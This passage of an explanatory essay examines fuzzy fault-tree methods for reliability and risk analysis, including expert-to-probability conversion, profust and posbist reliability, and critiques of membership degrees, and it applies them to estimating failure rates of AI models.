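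Multi-state trees have a further problem because the converted probabilities of a component's states may not add up to 1. Suppose the experts rate a detector's chances of being failed and of being weak as "low", and its chance of being good as "very high". Onisawa's formula converts these reasonable answers to 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.078, which add up to only 0.079. The analyst would have to convert only the two faulty states and subtract their probabilities from 1 to get the probability of the good state.

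Sahin, Yazidi and colleagues (2021) also raise objections in *On Converting Crisp Failure Possibility into Probability for Reliability of Complex Systems*, arguing that one of the formulas used for this conversion has drawbacks. They discuss ways to improve the formula and suggest that researchers rethink earlier studies.

Defuzzifying the valve's fuzzy number discards the spread in the experts' answers. The analyst can easily keep that spread by converting each end of an alpha-cut instead, because the formula always gives a higher probability for a higher score. The outer limits, 0.18 and 0.48, become 0.00015 and 0.0043, a 28-fold range that the single figure of 0.0012 does not show. The flat top, from 0.30 to 0.36, becomes 0.0009 to 0.0016. The analyst can then carry the resulting fuzzy probability up the tree with the two-run method.

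### A test on fifteen reactor failures

Purba compared the whole procedure with real failure data. The data came from the protection systems of American reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, which shut the reactor down in an emergency, and covered the years 1984 to 1998. He used 15 basic events with probabilities from 0.000000041 to 0.00061. Five experts rated each event on a scale of seven words, and he converted their combined answers with five defuzzification techniques:

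| Technique | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| **Purba's area technique** | 1% | 24% |
| **Centroid's position times its height** | 16% | 326% |
| **Left and right ranking** | 50 times the true figure | 1,211 times |
| **Centroid** | 56 times | 628 times |
| **Centroid's distance from the origin** | 93 times | 36,785 times |

The area technique's errors average 9%, which would be remarkably accurate for estimates based on a few words. It gives a probability of 0.00000003 that at least half the control rods fail to insert, while the distance technique gives 0.0015 from the same answers.

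Much of this contest was over before any expert answered. For a triangular number (a, b, c), Purba's results follow the formula

score = (4a + b + c) / 18

This counts the lower limit four times, and since none of the three values can exceed 1, the score can't exceed 6/18, or one third. Onisawa's formula turns a score of one third into 0.0013, which is therefore the highest probability this technique can give. The distance technique can't give a probability below 0.0013, because the centroid of a triangle always has a height of one third and so is at least that far from the origin. All 15 true probabilities are below 0.0013, so the distance technique would have overestimated every one of them whatever the experts said.

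Purba also fitted the scale to this kind of data. He required every result to lie between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻², a range he took from published nuclear data, including the report that supplied the 15 test probabilities. He tried three triangles for "moderate" and kept the one that gave the lowest probability, because nuclear failures are mostly rare. These choices make sense for a reactor scale, but they make the test a weak check of the scale.

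The experts' answers are a bigger concern. Purba introduces them with the words "Let us assume that we ask five experts", which suggests that he made them up for illustration. Their pattern supports that reading. He defines each word by a range of probabilities, but with his own triangles and technique, three of the seven words convert to a figure above their range:

| Word | Range in the definition | Probability after conversion |
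|---|---|---|
| **Very low** | below 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| **Low** | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| **Reasonably low** | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| **Moderate** | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| **Reasonably high** | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **High** | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **Very high** | above 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |

An expert who knew the true probabilities and followed the definitions would therefore often get too high a result. For example, one of the power supplies fails with probability 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is "reasonably high" by definition, and that word converts to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. But all five experts in the test answer "moderate", which converts to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true value. Across the whole test, only 14 of the 75 answers match the definitions, and 60 are too low, by about the amount needed to cancel the error in the conversion.

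Real experts would be very unlikely to do this by accident, so the test shows that some choice of words can reproduce the known probabilities, but not that experts would choose those words. A fair test would fix the scale and the technique first, then question real experts, and then compare the results with failure data not used in the design.

*A fuzzy reliability assessment of basic events of fault trees* also compares such estimates with probabilities from operating nuclear plants and concludes that the algorithm is suitable. It raises the same two questions about where the answers came from and whether the scale was final before the comparison. Purba and Sony Tjahyani (2014), in *Reliability Study of the AP1000 Passive Safety System by Fuzzy Approach*, later applied the method to a new Westinghouse reactor design. Engineers most need expert judgement for new designs, but they can't yet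 check the results against the design's own record.

### Scoring experts on known answers

Analysts often weight experts by their credentials. Purba lists publications, recommendations from other experts and experience with similar studies as criteria for choosing experts. Khungla and colleagues use a formal method to weight each criterion and then score the experts. Credentials are easy to collect, but a long career doesn't guarantee good probability estimates.

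Purba also describes an alternative by Cooke and Goossens, who weight experts by performance. The analyst asks each expert about seed variables, which are quantities whose true values the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. These should resemble the real questions as closely as possible. The analyst then assesses the experts on calibration and informativeness.

Calibration is the match between an expert's stated confidence and the results. Suppose an expert gives a range for each of 20 seed variables and is 90% sure of each. About 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 17,000 tries. The method also measures informativeness because calibration alone is easy to fake. An expert could achieve a perfect 90% by giving 18 absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly wrong ones.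 In the usual version, an expert's weight is the product of the two measures, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

This kind of scoring needs answers with a definite numerical meaning, which "low" lacks until someone decides which probabilities it covers. If the analyst defines it, as Purba did with his seven ranges, an expert who says "low" has in effect given a numerical range. The analyst can score that range and enter it in the tree directly, without a possibility scale, a defuzzification technique or Onisawa's formula. Words can still help an expert get started, as long as the expert can see and correct the numbers they stand for.

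Direct estimates also have problems. They may still cause bias, and the analyst still has to choose how to average them. If three experts put a failure probability at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.0037, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.001. But the analyst makes one visible choice instead of five or six, and can use the seed variables to find out which average would have done better.

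Estimates of rare events are hard to score by any method. Suppose one expert says that a component fails once in 1,000 uses and another says once in 100,000. The chance of 100 uses without a failure is 90% under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second, so that result barely helps to choose between them. For 3,000 uses without a failure, the chances are 5% and 97%, and the second expert looks much more credible. Seed variables therefore have to come from events with long records, and good performance on them is only indirect evidence that an expert can judge events that have never happened.

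### What carries over to AI

Reactor engineers who rate a valve can draw on decades of experience with similar valves. Purba cites a 1988 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency that found expert opinions agreed very well with operating data. That is a reason to trust nuclear experts on nuclear components, but not a reason to trust people judging a language model released last month, whose failures depend on what users ask and may change with the next update.

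The nuclear probability scale transfers to AI even less well than the use of experts does. With triangular fuzzy numbers, Purba's technique can't produce a probability above 0.0013. The language model that gave bad advice in 1.5% of its answers about fever failed more than ten times as often. An analyst who used the nuclear scale for that model would underestimate its failure probability even if every expert chose "very high". The analyst would have to build a new scale from data on how often AI components fail, then show that it holds for systems not used to build it.

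For failures this common, testing the model gives better estimates than asking experts. Three experts who call the fever error "low" add little to a count of how often it appears in 200 answers. Expert judgement matters more for parts of the tree that tests can't measure, such as how many people would try to misuse a model or whether an attack would go unnoticed. The number of attackers was among the quantities that Murray and colleagues' cybersecurity experts disagreed about most. A five-word scale would have made that disagreement harder to see, since two people can both say "high" when one means a hundred attackers and the other a hundred thousand.

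AI developers could produce suitable seed variables with little extra work, because they test new models all the time. Before each round of testing, experts could estimate what share of 1,000 dangerous requests will get past a particular version of a filter, or how many of ten simulated attacks a model will finish. The results would arrive within days. To write such a question, the analyst also has to specify the model version, the requests and the number of attempts, which "How likely is the filter to fail?" leaves open. Analysts could use the same questions to test language models that stand in for experts, as they did in Murray and colleagues' work, as long as the answers were published too late to be in the models' training data.

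A good record on such questions would justify giving an expert more weight on similar ones. It would be much weaker evidence that the expert can judge the probability of a catastrophe that depends on human motives, the response of defenders and a chain of events that nobody has observed. For a basic event like that, the weights would still depend mostly on the analyst's judgement of how similar the seed questions are to the real one.

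## When the boundary of failure is vague

If an AI advises someone to wait somewhat too long before calling a doctor, no test can settle whether that is an "unsafe answer". *Fuzzy sets* (Zadeh, 1965) offered a theory for problems like this, where the imprecision comes from a lack of sharp criteria for class membership rather than from random variables. Most fuzzy fault trees, like those of Dang and colleagues, apply this theory only to the probabilities of events that either happen or don't. A less common approach treats the failure itself as fuzzy.

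### Profust and posbist reliability

Cai, Wen and Zhang (1991), in *Fuzzy variables as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability*, identified two assumptions in ordinary reliability theory: a system has either failed or not, and probability fully describes its behaviour. An analyst can drop either assumption or both:

| | Two states | Fuzzy states |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | probist (ordinary reliability) | profust |
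| **Possibility** | posbist | posfust |

"Profust" combines "probability" with "fuzzy state", and "posbist" combines "possibility" with "binary state". Researchers have rarely studied the posfust combination, according to *Safety analysis for the posfust reliability model*.

Profust reliability is the version of fuzzy reliability theory that deals with vague failure. Cai, Wen and Zhang (1993), in *Fuzzy states as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability*, argued that engineers in various fields could not accept a strict division into "fully failed" and "functioning". In their theory, a system can be in a failed state to some degree, and probability describes how it reaches that state. Zhao, Quan and Cai (2014), in *A profust reliability based approach to prognostics and health management*, describe this as extending the possible states from just 0 and 1 to include every value between them,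 which suits gradual physical wear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Theory and application of possibility and evidence in reliability analysis*, recount that the original motivation came from computers that gradually lose performance. Cai (1996), in *System failure engineering and fuzzy methodology*, also discusses fuzzy methods for software and human reliability, where no part wears out.

Posbist reliability keeps the two states and replaces probability with possibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how feasible an event is. Cai and colleagues proposed it for small samples, which they considered a poor basis for estimating probabilities. The possibility that at least one of two events occurs is the larger of their possibilities, so an OR gate over failures takes the maximum of its inputs. Huang, Tong and Zuo (2004), in *Posbist fault tree analysis of coherent systems*, built a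 fault tree method on this theory for systems with very rare failures or scarce data.

In a series system, the posbist reliability is that of the least reliable component. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) present this as an advantage in *Measuring reliability under epistemic uncertainty*. They imagine 300 components in series that never fail, though engineers cautiously estimate each component's reliability at 0.99. Multiplying the estimates gives a system reliability of about 0.05, while taking the minimum gives 0.99, which is much closer to the truth. But the minimum is also 0.99 if the estimates are right, and in that case the system fails about 95% of the time if component failures are independent. The minimum helps only if the analyst already knows that the estimates are too pessimistic.

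Kang and colleagues also point out a drawback. A system must either work or fail, so the larger of those two possibilities has to be 1. If the possibility that it works is 0.8, the possibility that it fails is 1. This means only that nothing counts against a failure, but a manager could easily think failure is certain. Posbist reliability also doesn't help with the fever answer, because the analyst still has to call the answer either safe or unsafe.

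### The probability of a fuzzy event

Profust reliability needs a way to combine chance with degree. Zadeh had supplied one in *Probability measures of fuzzy events* (1968):

P(failure) = p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂ + … + pₙμₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and μᵢ is that outcome's membership in "failure". If every membership is 0 or 1, the formula adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count as failures.

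Suppose testers put 1,000 questions about fever to each of two language models. Model A gives 100 answers that are failures to degree 0.1, perhaps because they advise waiting slightly too long, and 900 flawless ones. Model B gives 10 answers that are complete failures, such as ten times the safe dose, and 990 flawless ones:

Model A: 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01

Model B: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The formula gives both models the same score. Separate states keep them apart:

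| State | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawless** | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Slight failure** | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Complete failure** | 0 | 0.01 |

The difference matters when the score enters a fault tree. Suppose a child can be poisoned only if the model fails completely and the parent doesn't check the dose on the packet, and parents skip this check 20% of the time. The probability of poisoning is then 0 with Model A and 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 with Model B. An analyst who used the fuzzy score as the probability of a bad answer would get 0.002 for both.

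Fuzzy gates don't solve this if the analyst averages too early. Suppose a clinic consults two models whose errors are independent, and an AND gate takes the lower of their two degrees of failure. If both models are like A, they give slightly failing answers together in 1% of cases, so the clinic's score is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If both are like B, they fail completely together in 0.01% of cases, so the score is 0.0001. Each model has a score of 0.01 on its own, but the clinic's scores differ by a factor of ten. To get the correct scores, the analyst has to carry the full list of degrees and probabilities up the tree and average only at the top. Until then, the work is the same as in a multi-state tree.

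*On the Expected Value of Fuzzy Events* generalises Zadeh's approach and includes another averaging rule, based on the Sugeno integral. For these models, the rule gives the highest degree α such that at least a share α of the answers fail to degree α or more. Model A scores 0.1, because 10% of its answers fail to degree 0.1, and Model B scores 0.01. For anyone worried about poisoning, this breaks the tie in the wrong direction, because the model with only slight failures scores ten times worse.

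### A fault tree for education, traffic and crime

Sugeno's work also led to an early fault tree for problems outside machinery. In *A Fuzzy Fault Tree Formulated by a Class of Fuzzy Measures*, submitted in 1986, Ichihashi and Tanaka wanted to analyse "soft systems" such as education, traffic and crime. They argued that this was difficult mainly because ordinary fault trees use two-valued logic. In their version, the basic events and the top event each hold to some degree.

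Their gates use fuzzy measures, which assign a grade of importance to every group of causes. Adding a cause to a group can never lower its grade, but the grades of separate causes need not add up as probabilities do. In their main example, each cause has a degree μᵢ and a weight pᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the analyst chooses a positive number q:

OR gate: (p₁μ₁^q + … + pₙμₙ^q)^(1/q)

AND gate: 1 − (p₁(1 − μ₁)^q + … + pₙ(1 − μₙ)^q)^(1/q)

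Ichihashi and Tanaka didn't work through a social problem, but a small invented one shows how the gates behave. Suppose that a road junction has poor visibility to degree 0.8 and fast traffic to degree 0.2, and that both causes are equally important:

| q | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| **Very large** | close to 0.80 | close to 0.20 |

As q grows, the gates approach the maximum and the minimum of their inputs. If the degrees are all 0 or 1, the maximum and minimum are the ordinary OR and AND gates, so the ordinary fault tree is a special case. When q is 1, both gates become the weighted average p₁μ₁ + … + pₙμₙ. This average has the same form as Zadeh's formula, but its weights stand for importance instead of probability.

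The weighted average no longer shows how the causes combine. If visibility is at its worst and traffic is slow, both gates give 0.5, whereas an ordinary OR gate would give 1 and an ordinary AND gate would give 0. A safety official would want to know which ordinary gate is right, because that determines whether slowing the traffic would make the junction safe.

The output of each gate lies between its lowest and highest inputs. Two causes that each hold to degree 0.5 therefore give 0.5 at an AND gate, while two independent events that each have probability 0.5 would give 0.25. The result describes how dangerous the junction is, on a scale the analyst set through q and the weights, and can't be read as the chance of an accident.

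### The argument for fuzzy states

The argument for fuzzy states is that some words for failure have no sharp boundary, so any cutoff between failure and success is arbitrary, and degrees describe the situation better than a yes or a no.

The first step is sound for many of the words people use about AI. Suppose an AI tells someone with a certain fever how long they can wait before calling a doctor, and 24 hours is clearly acceptable but 72 hours clearly isn't. It is hard to believe that one particular minute in between makes the answer unsafe. But many failures have sharp or nearly sharp boundaries, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or an answer recommending more than the dose printed on the packet. A fuzzy state would make these failures seem vaguer than they are.

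The argument that vagueness makes cutoffs arbitrary is weaker. The choice between 47 and 48 hours is arbitrary, but a cutoff of 2 or 200 hours would misclassify clear cases. Some cutoffs also mark a real change. For example, Czarnecki and Kuwajima's car couldn't crash if it missed fewer than 19 camera frames.

Using degrees also requires arbitrary choices, usually more of them. The analyst must decide where membership in "unsafe" starts to rise, where it reaches 1 and how it rises in between. If it rises in a straight line from 0 at 24 hours to 1 at 72 hours, advice to wait 36 hours is unsafe to degree 0.25. A common S-shaped curve between the same two points makes it 0.125. If 4% of a model's answers give this advice and the rest are flawless, the probability of an unsafe answer is 0.01 with the straight line and 0.005 with the curve. Kabir and Papadopoulos acknowledge in *A review of applications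 of fuzzy sets to safety and reliability engineering* that when users define memberships for words such as "low", the results may vary from user to user.

Defenders can reply that measurements can guide these choices. *System reliability measures using fuzzy sets* (Li and Kapur, 2011) treats success as a fuzzy event and bases the membership function for success on a measurable performance variable. It calculates the system's performance from that of its components. The delay in the fever answer can be measured in hours, but a flaw such as a misleading tone has no such scale.

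Zadeh's formula implicitly uses cutoffs too, because it gives the same result as trying every cutoff between 0 and 1, calculating the share of answers that count as failures at each one, and averaging those shares. For Model A, all 100 imperfect answers count as failures at the lowest tenth of the cutoffs, a rate of 10%, and none do at the rest, so the average is 1%. For Model B, the rate is 1% at every cutoff. An analyst who is unsure where to draw the line could report that Model A's failure rate is 10% or 0%, depending on how strict the definition is, and that Model B's is 1% under any definition. This is more informative than reporting 0.01 for both, and it needs only the degrees that the fuzzy method already uses.

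Using degrees of failure gives similar cases similar results, which a single cutoff may not. Classifiers with accuracies of 79% and 81%, for example, get almost the same degree of failure, while a cutoff of 80% would put them in opposite categories. This is a reason to record degrees, but it doesn't justify averaging them into a single probability. A few clearly described states, or results for several cutoffs, also preserve much of the information that a yes-or-no result leaves out.

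### Severity, votes and decisions

A sceptic may suspect that membership in "failure" is just a severity score. If μ measured the harm an answer does, Zadeh's formula would be an ordinary expected loss, and the two models would tie in the same way as the two online services with equal expected losses but different severity classes.

Defenders can answer that membership measures how well a word fits, not how much harm results. Answers that recommend ten times and a hundred times the safe dose are both completely unsafe, so both have membership 1, although the larger dose is more likely to kill. This distinction is fair, but it makes the formula harder to justify, because nothing in the meaning of "unsafe" implies that 100 answers that barely fit the word should count as much as 10 that fit it perfectly. Counting them equally would make sense if membership measured harm, but then the analyst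 should call it severity and give the hundredfold overdose a higher score.

The degrees might also be ordinary frequencies. If 4 out of 10 doctors call an answer unsafe, an analyst can report that fraction. Zadeh's formula then gives an ordinary probability, the chance that a randomly chosen doctor would call a randomly chosen answer unsafe. This idea is nearly as old as fuzzy sets. *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory* cites a 1966 paper by Loginov on a probability treatment of Zadeh's membership functions. In *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets*, Singpurwalla and Booker (2004) credit fuzzy sets with successes in control, pattern recognition and medical diagnosis. They also note that fuzzy sets have encouraged a belief that classical probability can't deal with the uncertainties of natural language.

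Zadeh himself held that belief. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, he argued that probability theory isn't expressive enough for statements such as "it is very likely that Mary is young", where both "likely" and "young" are vague. A defender could add that the share of doctors who vote "unsafe" can differ from the degree to which they consider a graded answer unsafe. Ten doctors might all consider an answer borderline but vote "safe" when forced to choose. The share of "unsafe" votes is then 0, although every doctor would have rated the answer unsafe to a degree of, say, 0.4. Votes can also split for reasons other than vagueness, as they did in HealthBench when a question left out context.

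This is the defenders' best reply, because it identifies information that a simple vote loses. But a degree that isn't a frequency has to be measured some other way. If the doctors give numbers directly, one doctor's 0.4 may mean the same as another's 0.6, and no later event could show who was right. Letting them vote "borderline" would capture the same agreement with a third state, and anyone could count those votes.

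A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a cutoff, even if the grading doesn't. A fuzzy score of 0.01 can't guide that decision until somebody sets the highest acceptable score. Defenders of fuzzy scores can say that it is still better to set the cutoff late, when the consequences of a wrong decision are known, than to make each grader set one early. Many decisions also come in degrees. For example, a developer can send more answers to human reviewers as the score rises.

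Both points are reasonable, but a late cutoff is useful only if the information needed to apply it has been kept. Suppose the developer will tolerate up to 50 slight failures in 1,000 answers but no more than one complete failure. Neither model should be released, because Model A has 100 slight failures and Model B has 10 complete ones. A single limit of 0.02 on the fuzzy score would let both through. Lowering the limit to 0.005 would exclude both, but it would also exclude an acceptable model with 50 slight failures and one complete failure, which scores 0.006.

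## Whether fuzzy numbers express ignorance or rename it

Suppose a fuzzy fault tree gives a system's failure probability as "about 0.02", with a membership of 0.47 for the value 0.025. A manager who can accept a probability of at most 0.025 will want to know what the 0.47 means.

Critics of fuzzy methods argue that a measure of uncertainty needs a meaning that people can check, either by observing what happens or by watching what someone chooses. They say a membership degree usually has no such meaning, so a fuzzy probability for the top event gives a decision maker no definite information, and the analyst has only renamed ignorance.

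### What a membership degree commits someone to

Cooke (2004) makes this argument with an invented animal in *The anatomy of the squizzel*. He once asked Didier Dubois, a leading advocate of possibility theory, how many legs a squizzel has. Dubois replied that Cooke would first have to tell him what a squizzel was. Cooke thinks this was the right answer, and he has the same reaction when someone asks him for John's membership in the set of tall people.

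He wants an operational definition, a rule that connects a mathematical term to something outside the theory. If Bob says that John's membership is 0.7057, the definition should determine which statements without the word "fuzzy" Bob must also accept. If there are none, the number means no more than a count of the legs on a "squizzel", a made-up word with no definition.

Probability has such a definition, which Cooke takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. One lottery ticket pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise. A second ticket pays the same amounts for the United States. If John can have only one ticket and picks the French one, he considers France at least as likely to win as the United States. If his choices among many such tickets are consistent, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. Cooke knows of no similar test for the claim that France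 belongs to the set of winners with membership 0.7.

He also objects to how fuzzy degrees combine. Suppose he gets an email from a stranger called Quincy and gives "Quincy is a man" and "Quincy is a woman" a degree of 0.5 each. If "and" takes the minimum, "Quincy is a man and a woman" also gets 0.5.

This is a good objection to using membership as a degree of belief, but Cooke is wrong to extend it to possibility theory. In that theory, the possibility of an event is the highest degree of possibility of any outcome in it. If the two categories exclude each other, no outcome belongs to both, so the possibility of both is 0. The objection doesn't apply to fuzzy fault trees either, because their AND gates multiply probabilities. They use the minimum only in the extension principle.

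Cooke credits Dubois with a serious attempt at an operational definition, and does not claim that one is impossible. Dubois derives degrees of possibility from people's choices, as Savage did for probability. The difficulty is that people must compare actions by their best or worst consequence alone. Suppose someone prefers $100 to a coin toss that wins or loses $1 million, and also prefers $100 to $99. According to Cooke, this approach then requires them to prefer $100 to a coin toss that pays $1 million for heads and $99 for tails, which means giving up an even chance of $1 million to avoid the risk of getting $1 less.

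Engineers sometimes choose this way about safety, though few people would about money. Aven and Zio (2010), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, describe a tradition of designing plants to withstand the worst credible accident, however unlikely it is. They add that this can make a design needlessly strict, which is one reason industries turned to probabilities.

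### Membership as bounds on probability

Dubois and his colleague Henri Prade also offer a reading that doesn't depend on unusual preferences. As Aven and Zio explain it, a membership function sets limits on a probability:

necessity ≤ probability ≤ possibility

The possibility of a range is the highest membership of any value inside it. Its necessity is 1 minus the highest membership of any value outside it.

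Suppose an analyst describes the probability of a basic event by the triangle (0.001, 0.002, 0.003). Values outside the range from 0.0015 to 0.0025 have memberships of at most 0.5, so the true probability has at least a 0.5 chance of lying inside that range. More generally, it has at least a 1 − α chance of lying in the α-cut. For the narrow cut at α = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum is only 10%.

The analyst has not specified whether the true probability is above or below the triangle's peak, the value that fits best. The range from 0.001 to 0.002 includes the peak, so its possibility is 1. Values just above 0.002 have memberships close to 1, so the range's necessity is 0.

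These limits do have a meaning that can be checked against people's choices. Aven and Zio describe the statistician Peter Walley's interpretation, in which the lower limit is the highest price at which someone would surely buy a bet and the upper limit is the lowest price at which they would surely sell it. An analyst who draws the triangle above should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the true probability is between 0.0015 and 0.0025. Enough records of the component would settle the bet.

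The critics' second step therefore fails for a triangle an analyst drew with such bets in mind, but it holds for most triangles in published fault trees, because the analysts took them from a table of words. When Purba's experts called a valve's failure possibility "low", nobody asked whether they would bet on the range the word stood for, so a reader can't read the numbers as bets afterwards.

Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, agree that phrases such as "degree of possibility" are not clear enough on their own. They want a clear interpretation first, then a procedure for questioning experts. They leave out fuzzy set theory because, in their view, it deals with vague statements such as "few leakages" instead of quantities with an unknown true value. A component's failure probability is a quantity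 with an unknown true value, so a fuzzy fault tree needs the bounds reading or something equally definite.

An analyst who is willing to ask experts about bets could simply ask them for probabilities. The usual objection is that experts find this too hard. Cooke disputes this, citing more than 10,000 expert judgements that he and his colleagues collected on subjects from rocket propulsion to volcanic eruptions. He found that experts had no trouble giving ranges with stated probabilities, although some without formal education, such as crane operators, needed an intuitive explanation. Cooke was defending his own method, but his evidence comes from practice and weakens the case for starting with words.

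### When knowledge is poor

Even if a single probability has a clear meaning, it may not show how little the analyst knows. Aven and Zio compare two probability judgements of 0.7, one based on a lot of relevant data and the other on almost none. A decision maker who sees only the number can't tell them apart.

An analyst using probability theory can address this by reporting a distribution for the unknown rate. Flage and colleagues compare an ordinary-looking coin with a process that nobody has observed. An analyst might give each a 0.5 probability of success on the next trial, but spread the distribution for the process evenly from 0 to 1 and concentrate the coin's around 0.5. If the analyst's confidence in the coin is equivalent to having seen 200 earlier tosses, half of them heads, then ten successes in a row raise the estimate for the process to 0.92 but the estimate for the coin only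 to 0.52.

A distribution still has to assign some probability to every part of the range, even when nothing is known about it. *Imprecise Probabilities in Engineering Analyses* (Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich, 2012) gives the example of a floor beam that must not bend beyond a strict limit. The engineers know only the lowest and highest possible loads. If they assume all loads in between are equally likely, they get an averaged result that depends on this assumption. An interval calculation gives the greatest possible bend, which is what they need to know.

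Imprecise probability, which HIP-LLM uses for language models, extends the idea of an interval to whole distributions. Beer and colleagues treat fuzzy numbers as a refinement of intervals. An interval requires exact end points, which the analyst may not know, whereas a fuzzy number contains a series of intervals from narrow to wide.

Some statisticians see no need to represent imprecision in probabilities. Aven and Zio cite Bernardo and Smith, who compare probability to physical measurement. If an instrument shows only that a reading lies between 3.126 and 3.135, people write down 3.13. The comparison works when the imprecision is small. The instrument's range is about 0.3% of the reading, whereas an estimate of a failure probability known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.003 could be wrong by a factor of three.

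Flage and colleagues have the more practical reservation that an analyst who feels a single probability is arbitrary must choose two numbers to specify an interval, and both may feel arbitrary. A triangular fuzzy number requires three numbers and a trapezoidal one four. Flage and colleagues also report that experts need a lot of training to think in intervals, and that many don't see what the extra numbers add.

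Flage and colleagues nevertheless reject the view that probability is all anyone needs, because the person who assesses a risk is rarely the one who decides what to do about it. Someone who does both may need only their own probability, but a politician who relies on someone else's assessment also has to know how much of the result comes from evidence and how much from the assessor's judgement. They therefore recommend keeping exact probabilities and adding a written account of the knowledge behind them, which should call that knowledge weak if, for example, data are missing, experts disagree or the assumptions greatly simplify the system. They would add intervals when the information already comes as intervals.

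Some events have no underlying frequency. Aven and Zio argue that it makes no sense to define one for a terrorist attack, because there is no large population of similar situations. An analyst can still state a degree of belief that an attack will happen, as a single probability or an interval. But a fuzzy number for an unknown frequency, like a distribution over frequencies, would have no true value to describe.

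### Ten events under one OR gate

A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. Ten independent basic events feed an OR gate. Engineers know only that each event has a probability between 0.001 and 0.003.

Interval analysis uses the two extremes:

all at the lowest value: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.010

all at the highest value: 1 − 0.997¹⁰ = 0.030

A Bayesian analyst might instead treat every value in each range as equally likely. In a Monte Carlo simulation that draws the ten values independently, the middle 90% of the results run from 0.017 to 0.023, less than a third of the interval's width.

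Both methods start from the same ten ranges, so the simulation's extra precision must come from an assumption, mainly that the ten values are independent. When the simulation draws each value separately, high values for some events tend to cancel out low values for others, and the chance that all ten exceed 0.0028 is one in ten billion. If it instead draws one value and uses it for all ten events, with all values still equally likely, the middle 90% of the results run from 0.011 to 0.029, nearly as wide as the interval.

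Separate draws make sense if engineers tested each component separately, because an unlucky result in one test doesn't affect the next. They make much less sense if one expert supplied all ten ranges, or if every figure was converted with the same formula, such as Onisawa's. An optimistic expert or a wrong constant would shift all ten in the same direction.

Cooke gives a much larger example, the yearly pollution from 2.04 million Dutch cars. If the errors in the estimates for individual cars are independent, the 90% range for the total is 74.9 to 75.1 million kilograms. If all the cars share the same error, he puts the range at 11.4 to 137.1 million. The wider range doesn't follow from the bell-shaped distribution he states, which would allow negative pollution. But the contrast doesn't depend on the exact figures. The study behind the example found a correlation of 0.04 between two randomly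 chosen cars, but 0.99 between two groups of 10,000 cars.

Fault trees behave in the same way. A correlation of 0.04 between the errors would widen the spread of the ten-event result by about 17%. With a thousand events, the same correlation would make the spread of the sum of their probabilities more than six times as wide as it would be if the errors were independent. An analyst with a large tree therefore can't ignore a shared error just because it is small.

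The manager with the limit of 0.025 would get very different answers from these methods. The last row of the table uses the triangle (0.001, 0.002, 0.003) for each event:

| Method | Probability of the top event | Chance that it is below 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervals** | 0.010 to 0.030 | no answer |
| **Sampling, separate errors** | 0.017 to 0.023 (middle 90%) | more than 99% |
| **Sampling, one shared error** | 0.011 to 0.029 (middle 90%) | 76% |
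| **Fuzzy numbers, read as bounds** | 0.010 to 0.030, peak at 0.020 | at least 53% |

The 53% is 1 minus the membership of 0.47 that puzzled the manager. So the 0.47 can have a meaning, provided the analyst chose the triangles as bounds.

Even then, the bounds may not hold after the calculation. Suppose each true probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.003. This is consistent with the triangle, because the chance of being in each alpha-cut is exactly 1 − α. Under the bounds reading, the top event's probability should then have at least a 10% chance of lying in its own cut at alpha 0.9, which runs from 0.0188 to 0.0208. But if the ten errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a million, because almost all ten values would have to be close to 0.002. The extension principle in effect assumes that the errors move together. Only the outermost range, from 0.010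 to 0.030, holds however the errors are related, as long as the ten original ranges are right.

All these results also assume that the basic events occur independently, which is a separate matter from the errors in their estimated probabilities. If the ten failures always happened together, the top event's probability could be as low as 0.001.

### A reactor system analysed three ways

Flage, Baraldi, Zio and Aven compared probability distributions and fuzzy numbers on a real fault tree, and Aven and Zio report the results. The tree describes a standby liquid control system, a backup for shutting down a boiling-water reactor, over 31 days. The failure rates of its components were uncertain. The researchers analysed the tree with distributions for all the rates, with triangular possibility distributions for all of them, and with a mixture of the two:

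| Treatment of the failure rates | Probability that the system fails |
|---|---|
| **All distributions** | average 0.0179, with a 95% chance of being below 0.0603 |
| **All fuzzy** | peak 0.0334, with at least a 95% chance of being between 0.0012 and 0.0725 |
| **Mixture** | at least a 95% chance of being below 0.0476 |

The fuzzy peak is almost twice the probabilistic average, but in Suresh and colleagues' reactor example the peak was below the simulation's median. A manager shouldn't treat the peak as a best estimate in either case. Aven and Zio note that the method doesn't guarantee any chance above zero that the true value is at the peak.

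The mixed analysis expresses ignorance most clearly. It puts the chance that the system's failure probability is at most 0.01 between 21% and 61%. A manager can see from this range that the information doesn't settle whether the failure probability is that low, which a single figure of 40% would hide. Aven and Zio point out that the manager may still want the analysts' own best judgement, because people consult experts for their opinions as well as their data.

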